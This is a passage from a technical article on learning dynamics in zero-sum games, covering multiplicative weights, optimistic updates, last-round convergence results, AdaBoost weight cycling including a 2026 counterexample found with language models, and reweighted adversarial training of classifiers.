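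### Updating on sampled play

In the table, each side updates on the other's exact probabilities. In most contests, each side would see only which option the other chose. Each side can still work out what both of its own options would have earned, so this isn't bandit feedback. But the log-odds move in jumps, with a rising by η if the learner guarded B and falling by η if it guarded A.

Exact updates leave the probabilities unchanged only if the run starts at equilibrium, p = q = 0.5. Sampled updates move them even from there. Both log-odds move by η in the first round, and the expected value of a² + b² then grows by about 2η² per round. With the best learning rate for the run's length, each side's log-odds end at a typical distance of 2.4 from zero, which corresponds to a probability of around 0.9 or 0.1.

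*Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras, 2021) analyses long-run play, assuming fixed learning rates and an interior equilibrium whose probabilities are rational numbers. The share of rounds spent in any region where every option's probability stays above some positive minimum, however small, tends to zero. Once play has left such a region, the expected time until it returns is infinite.

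For two players with small enough learning rates and almost any payoff table, including that of matching pennies, sampled updates provably lead both sides to spend almost all of their time playing practically pure strategies. This result is stronger than the one for exact updates, which are only known to push play to the boundary, where a player with three options could still be mixing two of them. In matching pennies, both sides are unpredictable at equilibrium, but with sampled updates they usually play with near certainty whatever has done well so far.

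Players can play almost purely and still keep switching strategies, as a simulation of matching pennies by Bailey and colleagues shows. Both players started at equilibrium with a learning rate of 0.1, and within 3,000 rounds they had moved to the boundary of the strategy space. They spent long stretches near one corner, where both play almost purely, and then moved quickly to the next, mostly in clockwise order. A player took six rounds to go from choosing heads 37.5% of the time to choosing it 62.5% of the time.

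The long stretches in which a strategy hardly changes may explain why regret stays low, because each of those rounds adds almost nothing to the usual upper bound on regret. Bailey and colleagues simulated 90 random games with 10, 20 or 40 options per player for 20,000 rounds each. They fitted a power of t to one player's regret and found exponents between 0.33 and 0.73, compared with 1 for the worst-case bound at a fixed learning rate. This is encouraging for average play, but it is a simulation result, not a theorem.

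### The latest versions and the average

The output of such a contest is often the most recent adversary or learner, and both can be poor. After 17 rounds of the example at η = 1, the adversary uses attack A 97% of the time, so a learner that always guarded A would limit the adversary's success rate to 3%. The latest learner guards A 62% of the time, so an adversary that always used B would succeed 62% of the time.

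The average strategies over the same 17 rounds are better. The adversary's average uses A 51% of the time and succeeds at least 49% of the time against any learner. The learner's average guards A 42% of the time and lets through at most 58% of attacks. Early in a run, though, an average can be worse than the latest strategy. After eight rounds, the learner's average lets through up to 69% of attacks, while its latest strategy lets through at most 60%, because the average covers only the part of the circuit in which the learner favoured A.

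Success rates measured between the latest versions are also hard to interpret. In the table, the rate falls from 0.50 to 0.42, climbs to 0.63 and drops back to 0.42. A developer who checked after rounds 2 and 6 would conclude that the attacks were getting much better, while one who checked after rounds 6 and 8 would conclude that the defences were. Both would be wrong, because the two sides are cycling. Testing each version against a best response, or against a set of older opponents, would avoid this mistake.

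Using the average is easy when there are few options, since the adversary only needs to keep a running mean of its probabilities. It is harder when each round produces a new model or a new attack. Averaging the parameters of several neural networks doesn't generally produce a network that behaves like a random choice among them. The usual solution is to keep every version and draw one at random each time.

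Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, do this for attacks on a learner that can choose among several image classifiers. In each round, the learner's side reweights the classifiers and the adversary computes the small change to the image that works best against the current weights. The algorithm returns a uniform mixture of the changes from all rounds. The last change alone could fail completely, because a change that fools one classifier may have no effect on another. With n classifiers, getting within δ of the value of the game requires only on the order of (ln n)/δ² rounds, and Perdomo and Singer report that far fewer are enough in practice.

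## Optimistic updates and convergence of the last round

A small change to multiplicative weights reverses the outward spiral in matching pennies, so that the latest strategies approach equilibrium along with the averages. Optimistic multiplicative weights replaces each option's latest payoff in the update with

2 × the latest payoff − the payoff before it.

The optimistic adversary predicts that each option's payoff will be the same in the next round as in the last. After each round, it adds the observed payoffs to its scores, subtracts its previous prediction and adds a new one. Each option's score is therefore its total payoff with the latest round counted twice, apart from a constant set by the first round. Against a frozen learner with exact scoring, payoffs never change, so the optimistic and standard updates are identical.

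### Damping the spiral

As before, let p be the probability of attack A and q the probability of guarding against it, with log-odds a and b. Write p′ and q′ for the probabilities one round earlier. If both sides use the optimistic rule, the log-odds change as follows:

a changes by η[2(1 − 2q) − (1 − 2q′)], and b changes by η[2(2p − 1) − (2p′ − 1)].

The first round has no predecessor, so both sides use the plain update. From the same start as before, with η = 1, the two rules compare as follows:

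| Rounds completed | Plain p | Plain q | Optimistic p | Optimistic q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.730 | 0.500 | 0.730 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.730 | 0.613 | 0.730 | 0.613 |
| 2 | 0.683 | 0.715 | 0.632 | 0.715 |
| 3 | 0.584 | 0.784 | 0.477 | 0.729 |
| 4 | 0.443 | 0.811 | 0.359 | 0.653 |
| 6 | 0.192 | 0.719 | 0.368 | 0.425 |
| 8 | 0.116 | 0.399 | 0.535 | 0.401 |
| 17 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.508 | 0.492 |

The rules first differ in the second round, when attack B succeeds 23 percentage points more often than A, after equal success rates in the first. The plain adversary lowers its log-odds by 0.23 and the optimistic one by 0.45. The optimistic adversary therefore passes p = 0.5 a round earlier, and the learner's guarding of A peaks at 73% instead of 81%.

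Near equilibrium, a and b trace almost circular loops, and each plain step ends about η²/8 of the radius too far out. The optimistic rule adds η times the latest change in payoffs. This change points towards the centre, as acceleration does in circular motion, so adding it moves play inwards by about η²/4 of the radius. Each optimistic step therefore ends about η²/8 of the radius closer to the centre than it began.

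At η = 0.1, the optimistic rule halves the distance from equilibrium in about 550 rounds, roughly the time the plain rule takes to double it. A larger η shrinks the distance faster up to a point, but above about 1.15 the optimistic rule is also unstable in this game.

### What is proved about convergence

Daskalakis and Panageas proved in 2019 that the last round converges in every finite zero-sum game with a unique Nash equilibrium, if η is small enough, as Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024) recount in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*. The 2019 theorem gives no rate of convergence. Random payoff tables almost never have more than one equilibrium, but a table built from a real list of attacks may have several. If the list contains the same attack under two names, for example, every way of splitting weight between them is equally good.

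Wei and others added a convergence rate in 2021, again assuming a unique equilibrium. Their bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from equilibrium shrinks by a fixed percentage per round for any η up to 1/8. But the percentage depends on the payoff table and can be arbitrarily close to zero, even when each side has only two options.

*Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* (Orabona, June 2026) proved convergence without assuming a unique equilibrium. The theorem covers payoff tables and, more generally, any smooth objective that is convex in one side's probabilities and concave in the other's, provided that both sides start with some probability on every option. The learning rate η must be below 1/(3L), where L limits how fast the payoffs change with the strategies. For a table of success rates, L is at most 1, so any η below 1/3 works. The theorem gives no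 convergence rate.

Play may move slowly because it is close to equilibrium, or because a good option has such a small probability that even rapid growth hardly changes the mixture. Orabona therefore had to show that play cannot converge to a point where a neglected option would do better than those in use. The proof uses the fact that near such a point, the neglected option's probability would grow by at least a constant factor each round. Orabona credits this part of the argument to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and documents the prompts.

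Researchers disagree about whether this is the first such result for ordinary zero-sum games. Cai and colleagues credit two earlier papers with showing convergence without assuming a unique equilibrium. Orabona argues that one of them, by Mertikopoulos and others in 2019, relies on a step that fails when probabilities approach zero.

### A small game with slow convergence

Cai and colleagues showed how slow convergence can be with a family of games that have two options per side. One of these games gives the adversary the following success rates:

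| | General model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.51 | 0 |
| Attack B | 0.50 | 1 |

At equilibrium, the learner uses the general model 99% of the time and the adversary uses attack A 49.5% of the time. Suppose both sides start with equal weights and use the optimistic rule with η = 0.1. Play then goes through three stages:

1. The learner uses the specialised model half of the time, which makes B much the better attack. The adversary moves to B, and the learner responds by moving to the general model. By the time the learner uses it 99% of the time, the adversary uses A only about 8% of the time.
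2. Attack A is now better, but by at most 0.01 per round, so the adversary takes about 2,500 rounds to return to its equilibrium mixture. In all of those rounds the general model does better than the specialised one, and its lead in the learner's totals grows to nearly 700 successes.
3. The adversary passes its equilibrium mixture, which makes the specialised model the better answer. The learner has to work off the old lead first, which takes roughly another 2,500 rounds. Meanwhile, the adversary's use of A climbs to about 92%.

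At the end of the third stage, the attacks succeed about half the time, but a learner that switched to the specialised model would reduce this to 8%. The duality gap, which adds up what each side could gain by switching to its best response, is therefore over 0.4 after about 5,000 rounds. Play then repeats the circuit in smaller and smaller loops.

In the general version, attack A succeeds at a rate of 0.5 + δ against the general model, and the delay grows in proportion to 1/δ. With δ = 0.001, the same stages take about ten times as long. Cai and colleagues prove that for every sufficiently small δ, the duality gap still exceeds a fixed constant at some point after a number of rounds proportional to 1/δ. So no bound on the last round can depend only on the number of options and the number of rounds, at least with a constant learning rate. They conjecture that a falling learning rate doesn't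 help. In their simulation with an adaptive rate, the loops were smaller but took longer.

They attribute the delay to a lack of forgetfulness. They don't define the term formally, but roughly it means that a rule which adds up all past payoffs keeps favoring an old leader after the reason for its lead has gone. The adversary was slow to recover after a patch for the same reason. Counting the latest round twice makes little difference when the lead is 700 successes.

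Optimistic gradient descent retains less information about past payoffs. It adds payoffs directly to the probabilities, then moves to the nearest valid mixture if the result isn't one. Once an option has all of the probability, its further successes have no lasting effect, so the learner can start moving away as soon as the payoffs favor another option. Its duality gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, with a constant that depends on the number of options and the size of the payoffs but not on details such as δ.

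Cai and colleagues also tested a rule that adds up all past payoffs and then converts the totals into the nearest valid mixture. This rule uses the same geometry as gradient descent but keeps the totals, so comparing the two isolates the role of memory. It was slow too, so the exponential weights alone do not explain the slowness.

### Why play stalls near pure strategies

Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, published a more precise account in May 2026. They track an energy, the sum of the logarithms of the two sides' total weights, with the game written in zero-sum form. If the game has an interior equilibrium, any change in this energy equals the change in the summed divergence from it. Under the optimistic rule with a small enough η, the energy falls in each round by between 1/20 and 5/4 of

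η² × (variance of the adversary's payoffs + variance of the learner's payoffs).

Each side's variance is computed over its own options, using its current probabilities. The same kind of variance also determined how fast the adversary progressed against a frozen classifier. The proof requires a very small η, at most 1/252 for matching pennies.

The formula explains the long second stage in the game above. The learner almost always uses one option, so its variance is close to zero, however much better the other option is. The adversary mixes, but its two payoffs differ by at most 0.01, so its variance is at most 0.000025. The energy therefore barely falls for thousands of rounds.

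For games whose only equilibrium is interior, Lazarsfeld and colleagues derive a sharper version of the 2021 rate. Let δ now stand for the smallest probability in the equilibrium strategies. Their bound on the divergence after t rounds is proportional to

exp(−c η² exp(−2Λ/δ) t),

where c depends on the payoff table and Λ on the equilibrium and the starting strategies. It removes a leading factor of at least order exp(1/δ) from the bound of Wei and others. They also prove that in some games with two options per side, the divergence falls no faster than exp(−40η² exp(−1/δ) t) over any chosen number of rounds. Halving δ from 0.1 to 0.05 makes exp(−1/δ) about 22,000 times smaller, so the exponential dependence is a real feature of the rule. It is worst when both sides' equilibrium strategies are almost pure. Convergence can also be slow for a separate reason, when a change in one side's strategy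 hardly affects the other's payoffs.

Choosing the best round instead of the last one helps reduce the duality gap. In games with two options per side, an interior equilibrium and equal starting weights, Lazarsfeld and colleagues show that the smallest gap in the first T rounds is at most of order √(ln T / T), whatever the payoffs, which improves on the previous bound of order T^(−1/6). However, the strategies can remain far from equilibrium in all of those rounds, because the gap can be small even far from equilibrium when payoffs are nearly tied. Finding the best round also requires computing the best responses to each round's strategies.

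### Playing the average

An adversary can also keep the slow rule but change which strategy it plays. In *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) have each side run a rule privately and play the running average of the strategies the rule has produced. If that average converges, the strategy each side plays also converges.

The private rule needs to know what its options would have earned against the other side's latest private strategy, which nobody has played. Each side can work this out because payoffs are linear in the opponent's mixture. If ū(t) is the list of payoffs observed in round t, the missing list is

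u(t) = t × ū(t) − (t − 1) × ū(t − 1).

Suppose the learner's first three private probabilities of guarding A are 0.5, 0.613 and 0.715. It plays their running averages, so attack A succeeds at rates of 0.5, 0.4435 and 0.3907. From the last two rates, the adversary computes 3 × 0.3907 − 2 × 0.4435 = 0.285, the rate at which A would succeed against 0.715. Both private rules therefore receive the same payoffs, and produce the same sequence of strategies, as they would if those private strategies were played directly.

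With optimistic multiplicative weights as the private rule, the duality gap is at most

(ln N + ln M) / (ηT)

after every round T, for N attack types, M learner options and any η up to 1/2. With two options each and 1,000 rounds, that is about 0.003, compared with the guarantee of 0.037 for the plain rule's average play. The bound holds even in the slow game, because the private strategies still circle widely but their average does not. It also holds in every round without knowledge of T. A guarantee for one known final round would be trivial, since a player could do anything sensible until then and play the average at the end.

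This method needs the success rate of every option against the opponent's exact mixture. The formula multiplies measurement errors by the number of rounds, so an error of 0.001 in round 1,000 becomes an error of about 1 in a payoff that should lie between 0 and 1. Under bandit feedback, Cai and colleagues have both sides hold each averaged strategy for many rounds, with some random exploration, while they estimate the payoffs. The holding time grows with the fourth power of the number of updates. For five options and a failure parameter of 0.01, the tenth strategy is held for about 230,000 rounds. The resulting gap after T rounds shrinks roughly like T^(−1/5), so halving it takes about 32 times as many rounds.

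Both sides have to follow the procedure. If the learner doesn't play a running average, the recovered payoffs no longer describe any real strategy. Cai and colleagues suggest that a player track its regret, which cannot grow faster than ln T when everyone follows the procedure, and switch to an ordinary low-regret rule if it does.

### Looking further ahead

The forward-looking best-response rule uses a much more aggressive prediction. In each round, both sides first take a trial step with a very large learning rate ξ, which moves them almost all the way to a best response. They then return to their previous strategies and make an ordinary small update, as if the opponent had played its trial strategy. *Forward Looking Best-Response Multiplicative Weights Update Methods for Bilinear Zero-sum Games* proved last-round convergence for games with a unique equilibrium but gave no convergence rate.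 In its experiments, the rule was about ten times as fast as optimistic multiplicative weights on small games and hundreds of times as fast on some larger ones.

In August 2026, *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* gave the missing rate for convergence, which happens in two phases. In the first, the duality gap falls to about (4 ln n + 6)η, where n is the number of options per side. If both sides choose η to suit a target gap of ε, reaching it takes on the order of (1/ε²) ln(1/ε) rounds for any payoff table, even if the equilibrium is not unique. The second phase requires a unique equilibrium and converges to it at a geometric rate that depends on the game.

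The theorem for the first phase needs a large ξ, but the theorem for the second needs ηξ < 1, and no single value satisfies both. The proposed remedy is to reduce ξ between phases. On rock-paper-scissors, the rule stalled at a gap of 0.01 when the trial step was a full best response, then overtook optimistic gradient descent after switching to ξ = 100. With η = 0.1, that makes ηξ = 10, which still violates the second theorem's condition. With the switch, the rule matched gradient descent on random games and beat it on larger versions of rock-paper-scissors. A simpler version without the switch was somewhat slower than gradient descent on random games.

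The rule also beat gradient descent on the slow game described above. Its updates still accumulate over time, but no large lead can form. As soon as the learner uses the general model often enough to make A the better attack, it updates as if the adversary had already switched to A. This evidence comes from one game and doesn't prove that the rule is forgetful in general.

However, the rule can have high regret. If the trial strategies count as rounds of play, then from some starting points in matching pennies a player's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. An adversary using the rule therefore loses the protection that low regret gives against an uncooperative learner.

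### What an adversary can use

An adversary can't by itself make the last round converge. If it uses the optimistic rule in matching pennies while the learner uses the plain one, play still drifts away from equilibrium. At η = 1, the distance from equilibrium grows by about 5% per round when play is close to it, compared with 12% when both use the plain rule. At smaller learning rates the drift is very slow, but play doesn't converge.

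Optimism also weakens the guarantee against a learner that behaves arbitrarily. When payoffs can change completely from one round to the next, the regret bound behind the average-play result becomes ln N/η + ηT. For five attack types and 1,000 rounds, the best η gives a bound of about 80 successes, compared with 28 for the plain rule. This is only a difference between bounds, but it means an adversary should have some reason to expect payoffs to change gradually before using optimism.

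Optimistic updates also need accurate payoffs to converge in the last round. If each side sees only which option the other chose, sampling noise adds about 2η² per round to a² + b² near equilibrium, while damping removes a fraction of about η²/4 of that sum. These effects balance when a² + b² is about 8, which puts each side's typical probability near 0.88 or 0.12. This estimate is rough because damping weakens away from the centre. Lowering η doesn't solve the problem, since both effects shrink in proportion to η². Other algorithms have last-round guarantees with noisy payoffs, and the fastest rate that Cai and colleagues list for them is about T^(−1/7).

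None of these theorems covers neural-network training, where payoffs are generally neither linear nor concave in the parameters. A developer could still apply them by fixing a list of trained attackers and defenders and updating only the probability of using each one. But if the developer has already measured the success rate of every attacker against every defender, linear programming finds an equilibrium directly. The iterative rules are more useful when there are too many pairs to measure, or when each side can observe only its own payoffs.

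## AdaBoost: reweighted examples against a learner with a fixed rule

AdaBoost, short for adaptive boosting, builds an accurate classifier out of many inaccurate ones. It keeps a weight on every training example. In each round, a learner picks a simple classifier that does well on the weighted examples, and AdaBoost shifts weight towards the examples this classifier gets wrong. At the end, all the chosen classifiers vote. Freund and Schapire introduced the method in 1997, in the same paper as Hedge.

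The part of AdaBoost that sets the weights is an adversary. Its options are training examples instead of attack types, and an attack succeeds when the learner's current classifier mislabels the example. The adversary sees the result for every example, so it isn't limited to bandit feedback. Unlike in matching pennies, only the adversary reweights. The learner follows a fixed rule of always playing a best response, which is the classifier on a finite list with the lowest error under the current weights.

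### The update

Write D(i) for the weight of example i, with all the weights adding up to 1. Let M(i) be +1 if the current classifier labels example i correctly and −1 if it doesn't. The classifier's edge, r, is the weight it gets right minus the weight it gets wrong:

r = Σ D(i) M(i).

A classifier with an edge of 0 is no better than a coin toss, and one with an edge of 1 makes no mistakes. The learner picks the classifier with the largest edge, and the adversary replaces each weight with

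D(i) / (1 + r M(i)).

Rudin, Daubechies and Schapire (2004), in *The Dynamics of AdaBoost*, rewrote AdaBoost's original exponential update so that it divides the weight of each correctly labelled example by 1 + r and the weight of each mislabelled one by 1 − r, where r is the edge. With an edge of 0.5, correct examples lose a third of their weight and mislabelled ones double theirs. The new weights add up to 1 without rescaling, because the total weight of the correct examples goes from (1 + r)/2 to 1/2 and that of the mislabelled ones from (1 − r)/2 to 1/2.

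AdaBoost is multiplicative weights with a learning rate η that depends on the classifier's edge, r. Each round multiplies the weight of a misclassified example relative to a correctly classified one by (1 + r)/(1 − r), so η = ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]. At an edge of 0.5, η is about 1.1, roughly ten times the rate that suited five attack types and 1,000 rounds. The classifier's weight in the final vote is α = η/2, so more accurate classifiers count for more.

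After the update, the examples that the current classifier gets wrong carry exactly half of the total weight. Its edge is now 0, so the learner switches to another classifier if any has a positive edge. Let ρ be the lowest value to which the adversary can reduce the learner's best edge by choosing the weights. If ρ is positive, every round moves at least ρ/2 of the total weight, so the weights never converge. Rudin and colleagues recount from earlier work that the weights do converge if ρ is 0, but in that case no vote of the available classifiers gets every training example right.

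### A three-round cycle

Rudin and colleagues worked out the smallest interesting case in full. It has three examples and three classifiers, and classifier 1 errs only on example 1, classifier 2 only on example 2, and classifier 3 only on example 3. Each classifier's edge is therefore 1 minus twice the weight of the example it gets wrong, and the learner always picks the classifier that errs on the lightest example. If the learner breaks ties in favour of the lowest number, a run from equal weights starts as follows:

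| Round | D(1) | D(2) | D(3) | Classifier chosen | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 2 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 3 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.600 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.188 | 0.313 | 2 | 0.625 |
| 6 | 0.308 | 0.500 | 0.192 | 3 | 0.615 |

From the second round on, the edges are 1/2, 2/3, 3/5, 5/8 and 8/13, which are ratios of successive Fibonacci numbers. The reason is that each edge determines the next. After an update with edge r, the example just missed has weight 1/2. The one missed a round earlier had weight 1/2 and now has 1/[2(1 + r)]. That leaves r/[2(1 + r)] for the remaining example, which is the lightest, so the next edge is

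1 − r/(1 + r) = 1/(1 + r).

The edge stops changing when r = 1/(1 + r), so r = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618, the golden ratio minus 1. Near this value, each round shrinks the remaining distance to it by about 62%, so convergence is fast. *Limit Cycles of AdaBoost* (Snedeker, 2022) connects the map from r to 1/(1 + r) with continued fractions.

The weights keep moving even though the edge settles. In the limit they are 1/2, r/2 and (1 − r)/2, or 0.5, 0.309 and 0.191. Take one step from the weights 0.5, 0.191 and 0.309. The learner picks classifier 2, which errs on the lightest example, and its edge is 0.5 + 0.309 − 0.191 = 0.618. The update gives

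- example 1: 0.5 / 1.618 = 0.309
- example 2: 0.191 / 0.382 = 0.5
- example 3: 0.309 / 1.618 = 0.191.

The same three numbers are now on different examples, and after two more rounds they are back where they started. Rudin and colleagues prove that the weights always converge to one of two such cycles, which go through the examples in opposite orders.

Averaged over a cycle, each example has a weight of one third. These are the adversary's equilibrium weights, and they would limit the learner's edge to 1/3. The three classifiers also have equal votes. Each classifier gets one example wrong, but every example gets two of the three votes for the right label, so the combined classifier makes no mistakes.

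AdaBoost does badly as an adversary here. The learner errs on only 19.1% of the weight each round, while any single example, used throughout, would succeed in a third of the rounds. The adversary's regret therefore grows by about 142 successes every 1,000 rounds. A well-chosen constant learning rate would limit it to about 23 over 1,000 rounds. AdaBoost's large steps put half of the weight on the example the learner has just missed, which the learner gets right in the next round. The average play is still at equilibrium because the average-play theorem depends on the sum of the two sides' regrets, and the learner's negative regret cancels the adversary's.

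### What cycles imply about margins

AdaBoost's users care about the vote rather than the weights. The margin of an example is the share of the vote for its correct label minus the share for the wrong one. The margin of a combined classifier is the smallest margin of any training example, which is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 in the three-example case. By the minmax theorem, the largest margin any vote can achieve equals ρ, so no other vote has a larger margin in that case.

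Classifiers with large margins tend to perform well on new data, but not reliably. Rudin and colleagues cite experiments in which algorithms designed to maximise the margin did worse on test data than AdaBoost.

If the weights cycle, all the examples that keep any weight share the smallest margin. In each round, AdaBoost in effect multiplies an example's weight by exp(−αM(i)) and then rescales all the weights by a common factor. Over a full cycle, the weight is multiplied by exp(−s(i)) and a shared constant, where s(i) is the sum of αM(i) over the cycle. For the weights to return to their starting values, s(i) must be the same for every example that keeps its weight. Dividing s(i) by the sum of the α's gives the example's margin, so these examples have equal margins. An example with a larger margin loses the same fraction of its weight in every cycle, so its weight shrinks toward zero. Rudin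 and colleagues call the examples that share the smallest margin support vectors.

This doesn't make the shared margin as large as possible. An earlier result guarantees AdaBoost at least half of the maximum margin, and experiments had suggested that it reaches the maximum in the long run. Rudin and colleagues showed that it sometimes doesn't, using a case with eight examples and eight classifiers in which the weights cycle.

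In practice, the learner may not find the classifier with the largest edge, so Rudin and colleagues also studied a learner that may choose any classifier with an edge of at least ρ. They found a case with four examples and five classifiers where this looser rule can miss the maximum margin, even though always choosing the classifier with the largest edge reaches it.

In the three-example case, the choice of rule changes the cycle but not the result. Snedeker describes a learner that takes the first edge above 0.4 instead of the largest, which makes the edges alternate between 0.707 and 0.414. The learner then errs on one example every second round and on each of the other two every fourth. But the classifier it uses twice as often gets half the voting weight each time, so the three classifiers still have equal total votes.

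### Does AdaBoost always cycle?

Rudin and colleagues also ran AdaBoost on randomly generated tables of right and wrong answers. Small tables almost always led to cycles, and cycles appeared even with hundreds of dimensions. But in one case the weights moved in and out of cyclic behaviour and depended sensitively on the starting point, which suggests chaos. Rudin, Schapire and Daubechies (2012), in *Open Problem*, asked whether the weights always converge to a finite cycle, meaning a fixed sequence of states that repeats. The question assumes that the learner follows the strict rule, and papers on it call this version optimal or exhaustive AdaBoost.

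The evidence from real data is mixed. Snedeker looked for runs in which the learner never gets the same example wrong twice in a row, as in the three-example case. Such runs occurred in data sets with several hundred examples, and in some, including the *Iris* flower data, the edge settled at 0.618. Snedeker suspects that this condition underlies most cycles but doesn't prove it. *On the Convergence Properties of Optimal AdaBoost* (Belanich and Ortiz, 2015) reports evidence against cycling on several real data sets. A finite run can't settle the question either way, because a cycle may be very long or take a long time to appear.

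Belanich and Ortiz took up the easier question of whether long-run averages converge, regardless of whether the weights cycle. If the weights cycle, the averages converge because the average over many rounds approaches the average over one cycle. Without a cycle, they need a condition that rules out ties for the best classifier, which held on every real data set they tried.

Belanich and Ortiz first show that the update has an invariant measure, a probability distribution over possible weights that the update leaves unchanged. By Birkhoff's ergodic theorem, the average over rounds of almost any function of the weights then converges from almost every starting point with respect to that distribution. The vote a classifier accumulates, divided by the number of rounds, is such an average, so the combined classifier converges, as do the margins of the examples and the error rate on new data.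 The statistician Leo Breiman had conjectured that AdaBoost is ergodic, which would make these averages the same for almost all starting points. Belanich and Ortiz could not prove this, but their convergence result does not depend on it.

AdaBoost's test error can converge without being low. Belanich and Ortiz ran AdaBoost for 20,000 rounds on a heart-disease data set. The combined classifier seemed to overfit for the first 5,000 rounds, and then its test error levelled off. They argue that stability is a more consistent feature of AdaBoost than its better-known resistance to overfitting.

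### A counterexample with 2,500 examples

*Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (Wang, April 2026, since revised) answers no to the 2012 question. It constructs a case with 2,500 examples and eight classifiers in which ρ is 1/5 and the weights never converge to a finite cycle.

The construction combines two small problems, A and B. Each has four classifiers, with the following results:

| | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Classifier 3 | Classifier 4 |
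|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Example 2 | wrong | right | right | right |
| Example 3 | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| Example 4 | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Example 5 (only in B) | right | wrong | right | right |

Each example in the full problem is a pair, with one member from A and one from B, so there are 4 × 5 = 20 kinds. Four of the eight classifiers classify a pair by its A member and four by its B member. If the weight of each pair starts as the product of a weight in A and a weight in B, it remains a product. Choosing an A classifier then changes only the A weights, and choosing a B classifier changes only the B weights. In each round the learner picks the classifier with the largest edge, so only the weights of that classifier's problem change.

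From suitable starting points, both problems approach the same ten-round cycle, on which example 5 has no weight. The cycle has two five-round halves, which are identical except that examples 3 and 4 swap roles. Once the learner starts a half on one problem, that problem's later edges are larger than the other problem's edge, so the learner always completes all five rounds before it can switch. At the start of a half, a problem's best edge is about 0.274 plus twice its distance from the cycle, so the learner next chooses the problem that is further from the cycle.

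Each turn multiplies A's distance by about 0.307 and B's by about 0.452. If the two start at equal distances and A goes first, the turns run A, B, B, A, B, A, B, B, A, B, A. A gets closer in a single turn than B does, so it needs fewer turns. For the two distances to stay comparable, A's share of the turns has to approach

ln 0.452 / (ln 0.307 + ln 0.452),

which is about 40.26% with the exact factors.

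Wang proves that this share is irrational. If it were rational, some integer power of A's factor would equal some integer power of B's. Both factors are roots of irreducible polynomials with integer coefficients. The product of all the roots is 1/2 for A's polynomial and 1 for B's. Equal powers of the two factors would therefore make some power of 1/2 equal to 1, which is impossible. A repeating pattern of turns would give A a rational share, so the pattern never repeats. Each A turn also switches A to the other half of its cycle, where the weights of examples 3 and 4, 0.242 and 0.258, are swapped. The weights therefore can't follow a finite cycle either.

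At the end of each turn, the weights come ever closer to one of four states. They cycle loosely, in that they keep returning near these states, but the order of their visits never becomes periodic.

The construction uses 2,500 examples because AdaBoost normally starts from equal weights. Wang's starting weights for the 20 kinds of pair are all multiples of 1/2,500, so the construction includes a matching number of copies of each kind. Identical copies behave like a single example with their total weight.

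This would all be hard to see in a simulation. After 140 rounds, both problems are only one or two hundred-millionths from their shared cycle. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so rounding errors would start to determine whose turn it is after roughly 200 more rounds.

The case is also special. Wang shows that AdaBoost also fails to cycle from nearby starting weights with the same product form, but does not show this for other nearby weights. How often AdaBoost fails to cycle on ordinary data is unknown.

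### How Wang found and checked the proof

Language models did most of the technical work. GPT-5.4 Pro produced the key arguments, including the idea of two problems competing for turns. Claude Opus 4.6 summarised and criticised successive attempts and suggested looking for a counterexample. Wang chose the directions to pursue and told GPT-5.4 Pro to try a disproof after its attempts at a proof failed. The original solution took about two weeks and 133 prompts to GPT-5.4 Pro, whose responses took about 64 hours in total. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra later helped simplify it.

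The proof combines a conventional written argument with a program that checks sixteen groups of statements in exact rational arithmetic, including all the choices in the first 140 rounds. A second program, using different algebra software, reproduces the main inequalities, but it follows the same specification and shares some of the checking code. Wang notes that this isn't independent formal verification.

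The models missed gaps and errors when reviewing the argument, and Wang reports that human review took longer than producing the solution with them. Schapire, who helped pose the question, is one of three people thanked in the paper for feedback, but the paper doesn't report an independent check, which would be stronger than feedback. The checking code is public, though, and the construction is small enough for others to test.

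### A good vote from weights that never settle

Even if the counterexample is right, AdaBoost still works as a way to build classifiers. The combined classifier's training error is at most the product of √(1 − r²) over all rounds, where r is each round's edge. Since every edge is at least 1/5, this bound falls below 1/2,500 after 384 rounds, so from then on the combined classifier makes no mistakes on the training examples.

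The vote's smallest margin approaches the largest possible value, ρ = 1/5. On the shared cycle, the four classifiers of each problem accumulate votes in the ratio 2:1:1:1, which gives each of examples 1 to 4 a margin of 1/5. A's share of all votes approaches the irrational share that keeps the weights from cycling, about 40.26%, and B's classifiers get the rest. Any pair made up of examples 1 to 4 therefore also has a margin of 1/5, while pairs that contain example 5 have a margin of about 0.44.

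This works because AdaBoost keeps every classifier it has used. In the three-example case, the latest classifier alone always gets one example wrong, and that example has half of the total weight after the update.

The latest weights are also an unreliable measure of which examples are hard. In that case, three equally hard examples have weights of 0.5, 0.309 and 0.191, and which example has which weight depends only on when the run stops. A weight that falls towards zero is more informative, because the combined classifier gets that example right by a larger margin than the rest.

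## Classifiers and game agents trained against reweighted opponents

In AdaBoost, the adversary reweights training examples and the learner responds with the best classifier from a finite list. The same approach can train a neural network to resist several kinds of attack. The adversary then reweights attack types, and the learner responds with a network trained on the current mixture of attacks. Awasthi, Yu and colleagues (2020) proposed this method for image classifiers in *Adversarial Robustness Across Representation Spaces* and tested it with six attack types.

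### Robustness to one attack type

Ordinary adversarial training uses a single attack type. For each training image, the attack searches for the small change that most increases the classifier's loss, and the classifier trains on the changed image with the original label. The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a step that increases the loss, then brings the change back within the allowed size.

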